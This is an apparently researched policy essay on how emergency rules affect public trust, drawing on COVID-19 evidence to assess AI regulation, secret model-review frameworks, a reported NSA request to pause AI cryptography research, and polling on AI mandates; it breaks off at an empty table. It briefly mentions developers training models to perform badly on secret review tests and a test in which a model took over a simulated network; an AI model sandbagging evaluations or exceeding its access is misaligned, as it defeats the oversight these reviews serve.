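An AI order issued quickly might turn people against later rules, but governments have issued too few to show how often this happens. There is much more evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. In spring 2020, governments closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home, often at a few days' notice, and researchers have surveyed public trust ever since. Support for governments rose at first and later fell in many places. But some of the largest falls in the United States came years after the emergency rules had ended, so the rules can't explain all of them.

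### The early rise in support

In March 2020, a survey company happened to be interviewing people in 15 Western European countries when seven of those countries started national lockdowns. In *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (2020), Bol, Giani and colleagues compared people who answered just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after it. The two groups were similar in age, education and interest in politics.

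After a lockdown began, support for the party of the prime minister or president was about four percentage points higher. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy rose by about 3% of their scales, which for trust is roughly a tenth of a point from 0 to 4. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect. Bol and colleagues conclude that people understood why lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them.

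The European survey by Bol and colleagues was a natural experiment, which provides weaker evidence than a randomised one. Infections were also rising fast at the time. Bol and colleagues tried to allow for this, but the political scientist Dominik Schraff, who studied the Netherlands, found that the lockdown's effect on trust disappeared once he accounted for the existing trend. He thought fear of the virus had made people rally round their institutions. On either explanation, the rise in trust depended on a danger that people could see. The European survey covered only about a month, so it doesn't show how long the rise lasted.

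### Trust since 2020

In most rich democracies, trust in government has changed little since the middle of the pandemic. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) covers 20 countries that took part in all three of its surveys. On average, 43.2% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. The pandemic had probably raised the 2021 figure in many countries, and there was no earlier survey to compare it with. Countries also differed widely from the average. In Greece, trust fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, according to ot.gr (2026).

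The United States didn't take part, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that only 27% of Americans gave the same answer in a separate 2026 survey.

Americans' confidence in scientists fell early and then levelled off. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* reports that 87% had at least a fair amount of confidence in April 2020, compared with 77% in its latest survey. Nearly all the lasting decline was among Republicans, whose confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has barely moved since. It is now 65%, compared with 90% for Democrats. However, between 2020 and 2023 Americans lost confidence in all eight groups Pew asked about, including business leaders and journalists, who did not issue lockdown orders.

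The most dramatic changes were in opinion of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. In *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, Adkins (2026) reports Gallup's finding that the share of Americans who rated the agency's work as excellent or good fell from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021. This was because positive ratings among Republicans fell from 70% to 16%. The overall share stayed at about 40% until 2024, then fell to 26% in September 2026. The second drop came from Democrats, whose positive ratings fell from 65% to 20% in two years, while Republicans' recovered to 32%.

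The second fall followed President Trump's return to office and the appointment of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, as health secretary, and had little to do with COVID-19 rules. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) dates the latest decline in confidence in the CDC and two other federal health agencies to 2025. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) found that trust in the CDC's health recommendations stayed at around 75% from 2022 to 2025, then dropped to 50% within a year. Among Democrats, it fell from 92% to 34%. The Harvard figures are higher than Gallup's because people may follow an agency's advice without thinking it does a good job.

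In early 2020, 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC, the head of the health research organisation KFF recalled in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. By September, that share had dropped to about 60%. Trump was still president, so distrust of agencies run by the other party can't fully explain this first fall. The pandemic rules and Trump's public disagreements with his own health officials probably both contributed, but polls can't separate their effects.

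### Enforcement and willingness to comply

A government can lose goodwill by forcing people to do what many would have done anyway. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, asked 4,799 people in Germany how far they agreed to follow each of five measures if the government strongly recommended it, and how far if the government enforced it. The measures were a contact-tracing app, vaccination, masks, and limits on travel and on meeting other people.

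Enforcement made no meaningful difference to average agreement with the mask and travel measures, and it reduced agreement with the other three. The gap was largest for the app. If it was compulsory rather than voluntary, the share of people who fully agreed to use it was 18% instead of 36%, and the share strongly opposed was 41% instead of 22%. People who distrusted the government reacted worst to compulsion.

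The survey measured attitudes to hypothetical rules, and people who resent a rule may still obey it. Schmelz acknowledges this and argues for enforcing some measures. Masks and limits on contact or travel require people to cooperate repeatedly where others can see them, and such cooperation tends to collapse when people see others ignore the rule without being punished. Use of an app is harder to enforce because the authorities can't easily tell whether someone has left their phone at home.

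Studies of actual behaviour found that compulsion often increased vaccination. *COVID-19 vaccination mandates and vaccine uptake* (Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined rules that required proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants and gyms. Canadian provinces announced these rules at different times, so the researchers could compare provinces that had announced one with those that hadn't yet. First doses rose by more than 60% a week after an announcement. The researchers estimated that by the end of October 2021 the rules had raised the share of eligible people with a first dose by up to 5 percentage points in Canada, 8 in France and 12 in Italy.

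Mills and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The effect of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake*, compared six countries that required certificates with statistical stand-ins built from similar countries that did not. Uptake rose in the four countries where it had been low, but not in Germany, where it was already about average, and the result for Denmark was unclear. The study was not a randomised experiment, but it comes much closer to isolating cause and effect than a simple comparison of countries.

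The studies that found mandates raised uptake didn't measure trust, so Schmelz could still be right about resentment. A mandate may also affect different people's trust in opposite ways. Schmelz and Bowles (2022) warn in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* that a mandate can lower trust among the people it targets, especially if the government had promised not to impose one, but that vaccinated people may lose trust in a government that does too little.

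Austria went further than most countries and made vaccination compulsory for nearly all adults. Parliament passed the law in January 2022 by 137 votes to 33, but by the time it took effect, the milder Omicron variant had weakened the case for it. The government suspended the law in March, before anyone had paid a fine, and repealed it that summer.

### Did trust save lives?

Some evidence suggests that trust helps in an emergency, but it is weaker than people often claim. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as income, altitude and population density. Official preparedness scores were not meaningfully related to infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government more had lower infection rates, and the association was stronger for trust in one another.

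Bollyky and colleagues estimate that global infections might have been 12.9% lower if trust in government had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark, and 40.3% lower if the same had been true of trust in other people. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, but a correlation between countries can't establish that. Trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and better public services, and most of the variation between countries remained unexplained. *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* describes a study in which infections peaked sooner where trust was very low or very high, perhaps because people who trust each other mix more freely.

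A scandal in Britain gives better evidence about how governments lose trust. In May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across England during the lockdown. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used daily surveys to show that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic then fell sharply in England. Confidence didn't fall in the same way in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments and similar restrictions, so the officials' conduct probably caused the fall, rather than the rules themselves.

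### The backlash in legislatures and courts

Opposition to the emergency measures changed American law as well as opinion. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. The laws varied a lot:

- **Time limits:** Pennsylvania's voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment in May 2021 that ends a governor's disaster declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.
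- **Legislative vetoes:** Ohio's legislature overrode the Republican governor to give itself the power to cancel health orders.
- **Bans on particular measures:** Montana barred most employers from treating workers differently because of their vaccination status.

The first two kinds of law are close to what many supporters of deliberation want for AI, since they bring elected representatives back into the decision. Democrats in New York's legislature also withdrew the extra powers they had given Governor Andrew Cuomo. Laws of the third kind are more worrying because they remove an option from every future government, including one that faces a much deadlier disease.

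Several courts objected more to how officials had acted than to what they had ordered. In May 2020 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order by four votes to three because the health secretary had skipped the procedure for making rules. In October the Michigan Supreme Court held, also by four to three, that a 1945 law gave the governor too much power with too few limits. Within days, Michigan officials reissued many of the restrictions under a public health law.

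The US Supreme Court became stricter about emergency measures over time. In July 2020 it refused to lift Nevada's limits on church services, although the state had reopened its casinos. That November, after Justice Amy Coney Barrett replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it blocked similar limits in New York. In January 2022 it stopped a rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take regular tests, holding that Congress hadn't clearly given the workplace safety agency that power.

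Official inquiries have criticised governments for both haste and delay. Britain's COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the government had done too little, too late. It estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, and found that earlier and milder restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Australia's inquiry, which reported in 2024, found that trust had eroded and that people were unlikely to accept many of the same measures again. Both inquiries could be right, since a government can act too slowly at the start and then keep its rules for too long.

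### "In Covid's Wake" and its critics

The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that experts and officials closed the debate about lockdowns before they knew whether lockdowns worked. In a 2025 Undark interview, *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?*, Lee points to a 2019 World Health Organization report that found poor evidence for most of the measures governments later adopted. The report advised against some of them, including border closures, under any circumstances, but officials still said they were following the science.

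Macedo and Lee also object to how leading scientists treated dissent. Their main example is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, which called for protecting vulnerable people while letting everyone else return to normal life. The heads of two national health institutes tried to discredit it quickly. Macedo says the declaration "represented an important critical point of view that should have been taken seriously". Lee adds that surveys of epidemiologists couldn't settle policy, because these specialists are likely to value avoiding infection more than other people do and could more easily work from home.

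The book's most disputed claim is that American states with stricter rules didn't have lower death rates before vaccines arrived. Lee says in the interview that the evidence doesn't prove the measures had no effect, but it doesn't show a systematic benefit either. A critic writing in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy and Public Health* replies that the wider research shows control policies reduced transmission, and that the United States could have avoided 300,000 deaths before vaccines became widely available, mostly through measures short of lockdown.

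*Reflections and Revisionism*, a review by a self-described progressive scholar of public health law, concedes that experts were slow to recognise airborne spread, that officials wrongly discouraged masks in early 2020, and that the attempt to shut down debate over the declaration was troubling. But it finds the book one-sided because Macedo and Lee say little about the conservative politicians and broadcasters who played down the virus, or about the businesses that got bars and casinos reopened before schools. The declaration also never explained how to protect vulnerable people in a country where an estimated 176 million have a condition that puts them at high risk.

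A review on the law blog Balkinization describes the work as really two books, one about how elites handled disagreement and one about how well the states' policies worked. The distinction is useful because officials can be wrong to silence critics even when the critics are mistaken. The complaint about closed debate is more convincing than the one about policy, at least from the summer of 2020 on. In March, officials had little data and only days to decide, but by October they had had six months to commission studies and hear objections.

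There is less evidence that they lost the public's trust by closing the debate. Republican confidence in the CDC had already fallen a long way before the declaration came out.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, is probably the best recent example of a government acting quickly and getting results. The Trump administration announced it in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine on December 11, eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

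The programme saved time mainly by taking risks with money. It backed several vaccines at once, in case some failed, and paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine's trial had gone badly, the government would have thrown its doses away. The companies still tested their vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before anyone else received them.

Many people assumed that developing a vaccine quickly meant cutting corners. The share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, as Trump suggested a vaccine might be ready by the November election. In October, over White House objections, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told companies it expected about two months of safety data after the final dose, which made authorisation before the election practically impossible. Willingness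 recovered to 60% by late November, though strong trial results had also come out by then.

By 2023 about four in five Americans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths worldwide in their first year. Very few emergency measures have done better in output legitimacy.

Yet the COVID-19 vaccines remain controversial. KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* (2026) reports that fewer than half of American parents in a 2025 survey thought these vaccines were safe for children, while large majorities had confidence in the measles and polio vaccines. Opinion divides sharply by party, even though a Republican president started the programme. In August 2025 Kennedy's department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with the same mRNA technology.

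The COVID-19 vaccination programme apparently didn't damage confidence in other vaccines, at least at first. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026), the share of Americans who called childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, then fell to 57% in 2026. People seem to judge the COVID-19 vaccine separately, perhaps partly because of their experience of mandates. The government had first offered the vaccine as protection, but by late 2021 many people also needed it to keep their jobs.

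### How AI rules differ

Some AI proposals already use the pandemic as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) lists international vaccine coordination among the precedents for a system that could pause large training runs worldwide. The precedent is fairly weak, because governments wanted the vaccines, whereas a pause would take something valuable away from them. Even with that advantage, COVAX, the main scheme for sharing vaccines, had delivered only about half of its planned two billion doses by the end of 2021.

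The domestic comparison is more useful, but pandemic rules and early AI rules differ in ways that affect trust.

| | Pandemic rules | Early AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey | Nearly everyone, every day | A few developers |
| What the public sees | Full hospitals and daily death counts | Possibly nothing, if the rule works |
| Who can judge the results | Researchers who compare countries and states | The few people with access to the model and the tests |
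| Who fights back | Voters, churches and small businesses | Companies, their investors and their customers |

A government that blocks a model is unlikely to get the rise in support that Bol and colleagues found after lockdowns. Europeans had seen hospitals in northern Italy run out of beds before their own lockdowns began, but the public won't see a cyberattack that the block prevents. The block will probably also cause much less anger, because most people can switch to another chatbot, whereas families had no other school to use when lockdowns closed theirs. People would be angrier if a government halted all frontier models for months, because many jobs would then depend on the decision.

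Getting a few companies to comply is also easier than getting millions of households to, except where officials rely on developers to report alarming test results. Authorities can't easily check such reports, which makes them more like the contact-tracing app in Schmelz's research than like masks. Schmelz and Bowles (2021) argue in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* that enforcing a policy tells people that their relationship with the government is hierarchical, while recommending it treats them as members of a community. If companies react the same way, which nobody has tested, harsh orders could make them less candid about their tests. But companies also respond to money and legal risk, so protecting them from penalties for honest reports may matter more than the tone of the orders.

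The partisan split over the CDC is the most worrying parallel for AI governance. Both parties trusted the agency in early 2020, and within six years each had lost confidence in it. An AI safety agency would start out much less well known and could become partisan quickly, especially if a president used it against a company that the other party admired. The 2026 conflict between the Trump administration and Anthropic already had some of these features.

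It will also be harder to find out whether an AI rule was justified. Researchers could compare lockdowns across 50 states and nearly 200 countries, and they still disagree about them. A government that blocks a single model has no comparison group, so it can't count on good results to win back confidence, as they partly did for Operation Warp Speed. Its reputation will depend much more on how it made the decision.

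### Lessons that still apply

Admitting uncertainty has the best evidence behind it, because researchers have tested it in randomised experiments. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust. An official who says that a model has perhaps a one in ten chance of enabling a serious attack may therefore get less support for an order than one who claims to be certain. But the first official will still be believable if the attack never comes, which matters because they may need to issue another order the following year.

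Governments should publish the reasons for their emergency measures. The OECD found that people who think their government bases decisions on the best available evidence are more likely to trust it. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a government probably give it credit for using evidence well. The Wisconsin ruling provides a more practical argument, since it shows that a court can strike down an order that skips the required explanation and procedure while the danger is still present.

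**Emergency orders should have end dates.** No experiment has tested whether an expiry date preserves trust, and the evidence is indirect. When officials renewed emergency orders month after month, legislatures and voters imposed their own limits, some of them blunter than anything officials would have chosen. The pandemic also suggests that an order should say what would end it early. Austria's government was able to drop its vaccine mandate when a milder variant spread because the law required regular reviews of whether the mandate was still justified. The FRONTIER Act would serve the same purpose for AI by requiring an order to state the conditions for lifting it.

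In 2020 American health officials went from discouraging masks to recommending them, and critics were still quoting the original advice years later. Denmark's chief health official was more direct. In 2022 he said on television that, in hindsight, vaccinating children had done little to control the epidemic. One interview can't show that admitting errors preserves trust, and Danes were unusually trusting to begin with. But officials who restrict an AI model on uncertain evidence will sometimes be wrong, and they would do better to announce their mistakes themselves, because the company concerned will publicise them anyway.

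## Can secret evidence justify public rules?

Officials who restrict an AI model should publish their reasons, but doing so can be dangerous. Suppose a government holds back a model because testers used it to find a way into hospital networks. Criminals could copy the method if officials publish it, but unless they do, citizens can't tell whether the danger is real, exaggerated or invented.

### Kant, Rawls and Thompson on publicity

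Immanuel Kant proposed a test for this in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if those responsible couldn't announce the principle behind it without defeating their own purpose. If a plan works only while nobody knows about it, the people it affects would probably resist it, and Kant took that as a sign that it wrongs them. He added that passing the test doesn't make a policy just, because a ruler strong enough to ignore opposition can announce anything.

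Kant's test applies to the principle, not to every detail. Police can announce that they use unmarked cars and still catch speeding drivers, as long as they don't say which cars. A government could likewise announce that it holds back models that can hack hospitals, while keeping the methods secret, but it couldn't announce that it holds back models from companies that criticise the president. The two policies may look identical from outside, so citizens can apply the test only to the principle that officials admit to.

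In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens should be able to examine the general beliefs and evidence behind basic political principles, as well as the principles themselves. He limited this requirement to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, so it probably doesn't cover a six-week delay to one product. A lasting power to decide who may study codebreaking comes much closer to being covered, because it limits freedom of inquiry.

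Citizens need information to hold officials to account, yet some policies they would support can't work if they are made public. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a government may keep a secret if the decision to keep it is itself public and citizens or their representatives can review that decision. People would then know that the secret exists, roughly what it concerns and why officials are keeping it.

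The law professor David Pozen calls a secret "shallow" if outsiders know it exists but not what it is, and "deep" if they don't know there is something to ask about. Thompson's answer allows only shallow secrets. One objection is that admitting to a secret can give it away, since rivals who hear of a breakthrough learn where to look. Silence can also give a secret away, as it did in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

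### The withheld review framework

The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models, finished in August 2026, only partly meets Thompson's conditions. The public knows that the framework exists and has known since the June order that the tests would be classified. But officials have also withheld the criteria for which models the review covers. After Protect Democracy sued, officials released some pages, but Marcus found that they had blacked out nearly all the useful content, leaving little beyond the names of two people involved.

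The Cato Institute argues that the point of a government evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a hidden evaluation can't do. It accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. It concludes that a framework this opaque is worse than none. That goes too far, because a secret review may still find a flaw that the developer then fixes, which would make people safer even though they couldn't know it.

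The secrecy is also uneven. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out, and it describes a left-right coalition that wants the framework published. Hiding the rules from smaller developers probably does little to stop a foreign spy when several large companies can read them, but it gives those companies a commercial advantage.

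De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She proposes judging the process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer these questions:

- **What makes a model subject to review?** A developer should be able to predict this before it finishes training.
- **How long can the review last?** If time runs out, the company should be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power.
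- **Who gets early access?** About 100 organisations had it in August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.
- **How can a developer challenge a decision?** It should get written reasons, a way to have the restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority.
- **What will the public learn?** At a minimum, it should get yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction.

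Officials could answer all five without describing an attack. De Mooy points out that export controls have long worked in a similar way. The government published the encryption key length or chip performance that brought a product under control, but kept its assessment methods classified. Developers can game a published number, for instance by training a model with computing power just under the limit. De Mooy therefore wants the number to serve only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do. The exact test questions should stay secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them.

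The review may also have been stricter than outsiders knew. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't assess whether officials were right about them. If he is correct, this was a deep secret that even a yearly count of such decisions would have exposed.

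### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It mentioned discoveries by AI companies but didn't describe them. The same day, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*, the NSA and two other agencies said jointly that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

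A day later, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had paused too. Its anonymous sources said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November.

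Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that confirmed the weaknesses and the consultation with government over "what to disclose and when". The companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They didn't mention a request to pause, and they endorsed a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. So the public has only anonymous sources for the claim that the government halted a line of research at three leading AI companies, and VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied.

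The NSA was keeping both the attack and the request secret. Hiding the attack is easy to justify, since defenders can replace a weak cipher without knowing how to break it. Hiding the request was reasonable in October, when announcing it would have told other governments that there was something to find. But the NSA itself revealed that on December 2. From then on, it could have acknowledged the request, named any law behind it and said when it would end, without giving an attacker much help.

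This matters more because the NSA is considering lasting rules. According to Reuters' sources, people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get a first look at any significant finding. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers fear losing access to their own research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions, but the cryptographers who would need clearances haven't agreed to anything.

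Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One of the anonymous sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause may have used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the lead in general ability may differ from the lead in codebreaking, which outsiders can't measure without the evidence that the companies and the government are withholding.

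Hiding the details also made the warning harder to follow. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from the first day or so. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the advice that a common family of ciphers, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He guessed that RSA, another common method, might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume both were affected. An engineer who could replace only one that month would have had to choose whom to believe. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

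*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (Martin, 2026) reports that a second government vouched for the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was new and valid. He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and wouldn't name the ciphers. His statement is much stronger evidence if British mathematicians checked the result themselves.

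It is hard to tell from the NSA's record whether to trust it. In the 1970s the agency influenced the design of a national encryption standard without explaining why, and many people suspected a back door. Academics later found that the design resisted a form of attack they hadn't known about. But the agency also promoted a random-number generator that experts came to suspect of having a back door, and the US standards institute withdrew it in 2014. Outsiders couldn't have known at the time of either decision whether the NSA's secret reasons were good.

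### Iraq in 2002 and Ukraine in 2022

Secret evidence failed badly before the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons, and within days the government published a shorter version. Both claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped many of the qualifications. For example, it mentioned that some specialists thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons, but it didn't disclose that these specialists included the Energy Department's experts, who knew the most about enriching uranium.

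Members of Congress could read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons in a secure room. Press reports later found that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary before both chambers authorised war. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence had interviewed the main source for this claim, a defector, but the CIA had not. He later admitted making the story up.

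Outsiders who saw the evidence did find mistakes. When UN nuclear inspectors received documents about a supposed Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, they determined that the documents were forged and announced this in early March. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and search teams never found the stockpiles. Several governments had believed the stockpiles existed, but their agreement was weak confirmation because they had shared some sources. So it matters whether Britain checked the cryptographic discovery independently.

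Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the American and British governments disclosed much more and did so much sooner. In December 2021 US officials gave reporters satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Over the next two months the two governments described Russian plots to install a friendly government in Kyiv and to stage a fake attack as a pretext for invasion. They didn't release their sources. When a reporter asked for proof of the fake attack plot, the State Department's spokesman could offer little beyond his own statement.

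Anyone could check the troop movements, because commercial satellite companies published pictures and Russians posted videos of trains carrying tanks. But the claims about Russia's intentions were impossible for outsiders to check, and many European officials doubted them, partly because they remembered Iraq. The invasion on February 24 proved the Americans right. The disclosures didn't prevent the war, but they made Russia's pretexts harder to believe and probably helped Western governments agree on sanctions within days.

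An AI regulator can copy only part of this. Much of the belief came after a prediction had visibly come true, and blocking a dangerous model leaves no such proof. Cryptography is an easier case, because mathematicians can check a weakness they are shown even if no attacker ever uses it.

### Ways to check secret evidence

Unclassified summaries are the easiest remedy, but in 2002 the people making the case also chose what to leave out. A summary is more useful if it keeps the dissents and states how confident the analysts are. An inspector general who has read both versions could certify that the public one isn't misleading. De Mooy similarly wants a requirement to notify an inspector general or Congress when a reviewing agency fails to report. However, presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025.

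Legislators with access to secret evidence have the advantage of being elected, but they may not read it, or may be unable to act on it if they do. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned and angry" to learn how the government was interpreting the PATRIOT Act, but he couldn't tell them what the interpretation was. They learned it from a leak two years later. Since 1976 the Senate has had a procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection, but it has apparently never used it. The AI bills now before Congress would send emergency orders to committees, which would help only if members have expert staff and are willing to force a public argument.

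Security-cleared advocates, like those in the British tribunal that interests Dyzenhaus, can challenge secret evidence in court, but once they have seen it they normally can't discuss it with the person they represent. That restriction would be especially harmful with AI, because the company often knows its model better than anyone else. An advocate who couldn't consult Anthropic in June might never have learned that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under strict control orders must learn enough of the case against them to give their lawyers effective instructions. A company whose model the government wants to suspend should learn at least that much. Advocates might be more useful for representing customers and smaller developers, who usually haven't seen the evidence.

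Independent evaluators can publish results without teaching anyone how to attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has reported results from testing four large language models and released its evaluation framework as open-source software, so other researchers can build comparable tests. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model took over a simulated company network. It could add that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards and that nobody was defending the network. Readers could then dispute what the test implies for a real company without knowing how the model got in.

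An evaluator can also tell the public something about evidence that has to stay private. Suppose a company claims that its new model is safe to release, and shows an outside evaluator test results that it won't publish. The evaluator might report that it agrees with the claim, but that the unpublished results made the safeguards look weaker than the published ones did. Readers would then learn which way the unpublished results had shifted the evaluator's view. They would learn much less if the evaluator reported only that it had seen the evidence and agreed.

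Readers still have to trust the evaluator, which often depends on companies for access, as the British institute does. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may get less access next time unless a law guarantees it.

Some claims can be tested in ways that require less trust in the company making them. A company that can break a cipher, for example, can prove it by decoding a message that an outsider has encrypted, without revealing its method. VandeHei reports that the AI companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they could with enough computing power. They would therefore have to demonstrate on a weakened version, and outsiders would have to judge how far the result applies to the full one.

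Delayed publication suits flaws that people can repair. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. With encryption, the wait would be much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, while the British deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so publishing the attack could expose old secrets even after everyone has switched.

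Delay also weakens accountability, because the public may not learn that a rule was baseless until after it has done harm. Officials could also quietly improve their evidence in the meantime. They can prevent this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the sealed file on the day they act, so that anyone can later confirm the file hasn't changed.

### Which facts have to be public

People can contest a rule without seeing all the evidence for it, but they need enough to make a specific objection. The table lists what they need and what officials can reasonably withhold.

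| Subject | What to publish | What can stay secret | Objection this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order | Its text, who issued it and under which law | Technical passages | "You have no power to do this." |
| Coverage | The abilities that bring a model under the rule | Exact test questions | "You have left out a comparable model." |
| The danger | The kind of harm, how likely it is and who disagrees | How to cause the harm | "Older models can already do that." |
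| The checking | Who tested the claim and whether they were independent | Raw results | "Your second source is repeating your first." |
| The end | The expiry date, the conditions for lifting the order and when the rest will come out | Nothing | "You have met your own conditions, so stop." |

The NSA could meet this standard for its cryptography request by publishing about a page. It would name the companies it had asked to pause AI research on breaking widely used ciphers, state whether they could refuse, identify the outside mathematicians who had checked the weakness, and give the date the request would expire. Soghoian could then argue whether a pause of that length makes sense, and a foreign researcher could find out whether the request applied to her.

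Occasionally even the existence of an order has to stay secret, for instance while engineers repair a flaw that attackers would find as soon as they knew to look. A government can justify this secrecy for days or a few weeks if a judge and a legislative committee know about the order from the start and publication follows automatically. If officials want more time, they should have to persuade the judge again, with someone assigned to argue against them.

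## Do polls and elections give a mandate for AI regulation?

A government that can't publish all its evidence may point to public support instead. Most Americans want stricter rules on AI, and in November 2026 they elected a Congress in which many members had promised such rules. Supporters of regulation say this gives them a mandate, meaning a claimed authority to pursue a particular policy, based on an election result or polls. The claim is fairly strong for regulation in general but weakens as the policy becomes more specific.

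### What people tell pollsters

Several organisations that don't campaign on AI have polled Americans about it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* covers the pace of development, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers regulation among other topics. Fox News hires a Democratic firm and a Republican firm to run its polls together. Balara reported the network's two recent polls on AI rules in *Fox News Poll* (2025) and *Fox News Poll* (2026).

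Two other polls come from groups that want stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause on training the most powerful models, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, which promotes AI safety rules, ran the survey for its own *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result | Does the sponsor campaign on AI? |
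|---|---|---|---|---|
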